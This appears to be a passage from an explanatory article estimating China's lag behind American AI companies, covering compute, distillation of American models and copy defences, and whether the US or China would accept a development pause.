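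If American companies stopped, Chinese ones would catch up in six to 14 months, judging by these figures. It would take closer to six months if they could keep learning from existing American models, and closer to 14 if they couldn't. The draft treaty's estimate is about six months, and Gan assumes 12. By any of these estimates, a three-month pause would end before Chinese companies caught up, but a year-long pause might not.

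ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American companies' computing power or methods would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it. A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling adds about the same amount of time, a company that gave up half its computing power would lose only about a quarter of the 13-month advantage. Holding finished models back for safety tests might reduce the lead even less, because Chinese developers would also have to wait for new models to copy.

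Other estimates are similar. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months and gives the same 16-to-1 advantage in computing power, though it may rest on the same research. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports a gap of three to six months. The policy analyst Saif Khan thinks that gap could almost double without distillation.

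### What would overturn the estimate

The figure with the weakest support is how much distillation contributes to China's progress. ChinaTalk calls the evidence scarce, and some of it comes from experiments in which DeepSeek trained small models on the answers of its own larger one. In one test, Hindustan Times reports, 800,000 such examples raised a small model's mathematics score from 14.6% to 45.8%. That shows the method works, but not how much of China's progress depends on American models. Anthropic reports that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, which is better evidence that the firms found copying worthwhile.

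A slowdown would hold China back less if its companies learned to do without American models. The founder of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reportedly banned his AI researchers from distilling competitors' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, a Chinese news outlet reported that he thought copying could narrow the gap with competitors but would make it hard to overtake them.

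American companies are also trying to end the dependence. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects distillers to find ways round them. If the defences last, China should fall further behind at first. Gan calculates that halving the rate at which ideas spread would give a paused leader about three more months. But any progress China still made would come from its own work, so an American slowdown would no longer reduce it.

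A Chinese breakthrough or a large new supply of chips could also make these figures obsolete. The release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026 alarmed American observers who had thought their country was pulling away, according to ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*. One strong model doesn't overturn an average over many, but several in a row would if they were released soon after their American counterparts and trained without using them.

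### Whether either government would wait

These estimates give no reason to think China would choose to slow down. The state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's September proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy, says on the podcast that Beijing takes the risks of AI seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. If so, Beijing might discuss limits that bind both countries equally, but not an agreement meant to preserve an American lead.

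The United States may not wait either, however large its lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the country would have to be before it could slow down. None had a clear answer. She thinks the obstacle is mostly anxiety, which makes officials treat China's ambitions as achievements and any Chinese strength as a sign that the lead is disappearing. The calculation gives a rough answer, which is that the lead must be longer than the planned wait, with a margin for error. Most published estimates of the lead already meet that standard for the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require, so better measurements of China's lag may not persuade anyone who still objects.
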